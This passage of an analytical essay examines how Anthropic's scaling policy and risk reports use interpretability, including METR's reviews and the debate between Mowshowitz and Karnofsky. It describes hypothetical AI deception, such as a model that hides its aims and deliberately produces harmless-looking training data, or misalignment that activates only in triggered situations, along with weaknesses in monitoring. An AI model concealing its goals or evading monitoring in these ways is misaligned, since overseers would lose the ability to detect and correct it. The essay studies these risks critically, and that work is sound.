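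Anthropic also listed ways in which a model might become misaligned without leaving signs in the later stages of its training data. In one, the model reasons about its aims undetectably and deliberately produces data that looks harmless. Reading more of that data would do little to expose such a model, so evidence from its internals would be most useful in this case.

By August, Anthropic had expanded the argument to eight main claims about misalignment, none specifically about interpretability. Interpretability fits most obviously in the alignment assessment, one of four grounds for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment has not gone unnoticed. It could therefore strengthen that ground considerably without changing the overall conclusion much.

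Anthropic makes a separate claim about misalignment that appears only in certain situations, and acknowledges that some forms of it may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects. Interpretability may help less here than hoped, because the features connected with a harmful aim might not activate until a situation triggers that aim. Researchers would then still have to find that situation, as they would with a behavioural test.

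The August report discloses more about mistakes than the policy required it to disclose about interpretability. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz goes through the incidents the report covers, which include exposing models' written reasoning to grading pressure, training on misaligned behaviour in a production run, and failing to monitor agents that had access to sensitive resources. Grading pressure on written reasoning, which METR's review of the pilot had also found, makes that reasoning less trustworthy and evidence from inside the model more valuable.

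### METR's review of the misalignment argument

On 20 October, the day after Anthropic retired the alignment goal, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, its assessment of the August argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

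They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk if it arose. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Version 3.0 allows a developer to rely heavily on its models' limited abilities at first, so the review does not mean that Anthropic had broken its policy. But the argument may not last. Jurkovic and colleagues found the part about limited abilities most convincing, and better models will weaken it. Anthropic will then have to depend on its safeguards and its evidence about the models' goals, which the reviewers found much less convincing. Interpretability is one of the few ways to improve the evidence about goals without relying on the model's behavior.

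The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic's policy sets stronger terms for formal external reviews, under which reviewers can publish any concerns that do not reveal confidential information. METR expects different terms in future.

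Anthropic's reasoning about automated research had received a less favorable review earlier in the year. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

### Who decides whether an argument is strong?

Zvi Mowshowitz objected that under version 3, Anthropic promises a good argument and then judges that argument itself. Anthropic largely concedes this in the policy. It writes that companies may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment, and that the best solution would be for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are adequate, but no such body exists yet.

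Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal capacity. He expected its move away from hard commitments to upset some people. But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy, and had always warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself more tightly than it was.

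He is right that the board could always change the policy. His claim about the warning is too strong for version 1.0, because Anthropic did not add the exception for ordinary competitors until October 2024.

Karnofsky's defence doesn't answer Mowshowitz's objection, because a company with good reasons not to bind itself in advance could still let someone else judge whether its arguments are good enough.

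The alignment goal gives some support to each of them. Anthropic wrote the goal, chose the deadline, assessed its own progress and retired the goal, and nobody outside the company had to agree that it had succeeded. Public goals have therefore not made this kind of retreat harder. They have made it much easier to see, however. Anthropic published the old wording beside an admission that it had done less testing than it intended, whereas it did not mention the change when it removed interpretability from the policy in 2024.

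In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company could be the best available option and still not be good enough. METR's reviews are broadly consistent with that view. Anthropic showed outsiders a good deal of its reasoning, and they found serious weaknesses in it.

### The six questions

Anthropic's use of interpretability was a public goal between February and October 2026, firmer than the guess of 2023 but weaker than the "will develop" of 2025. Since October, the policy has covered it only through the summary phrase and the duty to report changes in practice. Anthropic expects to provide the strong argument about sabotage, but this is a condition for going ahead only in the two scenarios involving competitors.

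The trigger for that argument is broader than before, because it depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. The trigger for the plan that names interpretability is much higher, requiring either a model that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or a doubling in the rate of AI progress.

The table's requirements for developers vary by row. For sabotage, a developer must show that AI systems will not do the kind of lasting damage that makes a global catastrophe substantially more likely. For automated research, a developer can instead show that a catastrophe is unlikely, but must meet a higher standard of evidence.

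Anthropic names interpretability as evidence in its own plans but sets no minimum for how much it should contribute. It leaves interpretability out of its recommendations to others.

Version 3 sets clearer deadlines than any earlier version. A Risk Report is due at least every six months, and a more capable public model requires its own analysis. But there is no longer a date by which interpretability has to contribute anything.

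The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether a Risk Report is adequate, but more people can now challenge them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can order an outside review and must approve the reviewers, and at least 200 employees must receive the report's full text. None of them can reject an argument about a model's goals, except when the board and the Trust must approve the report.
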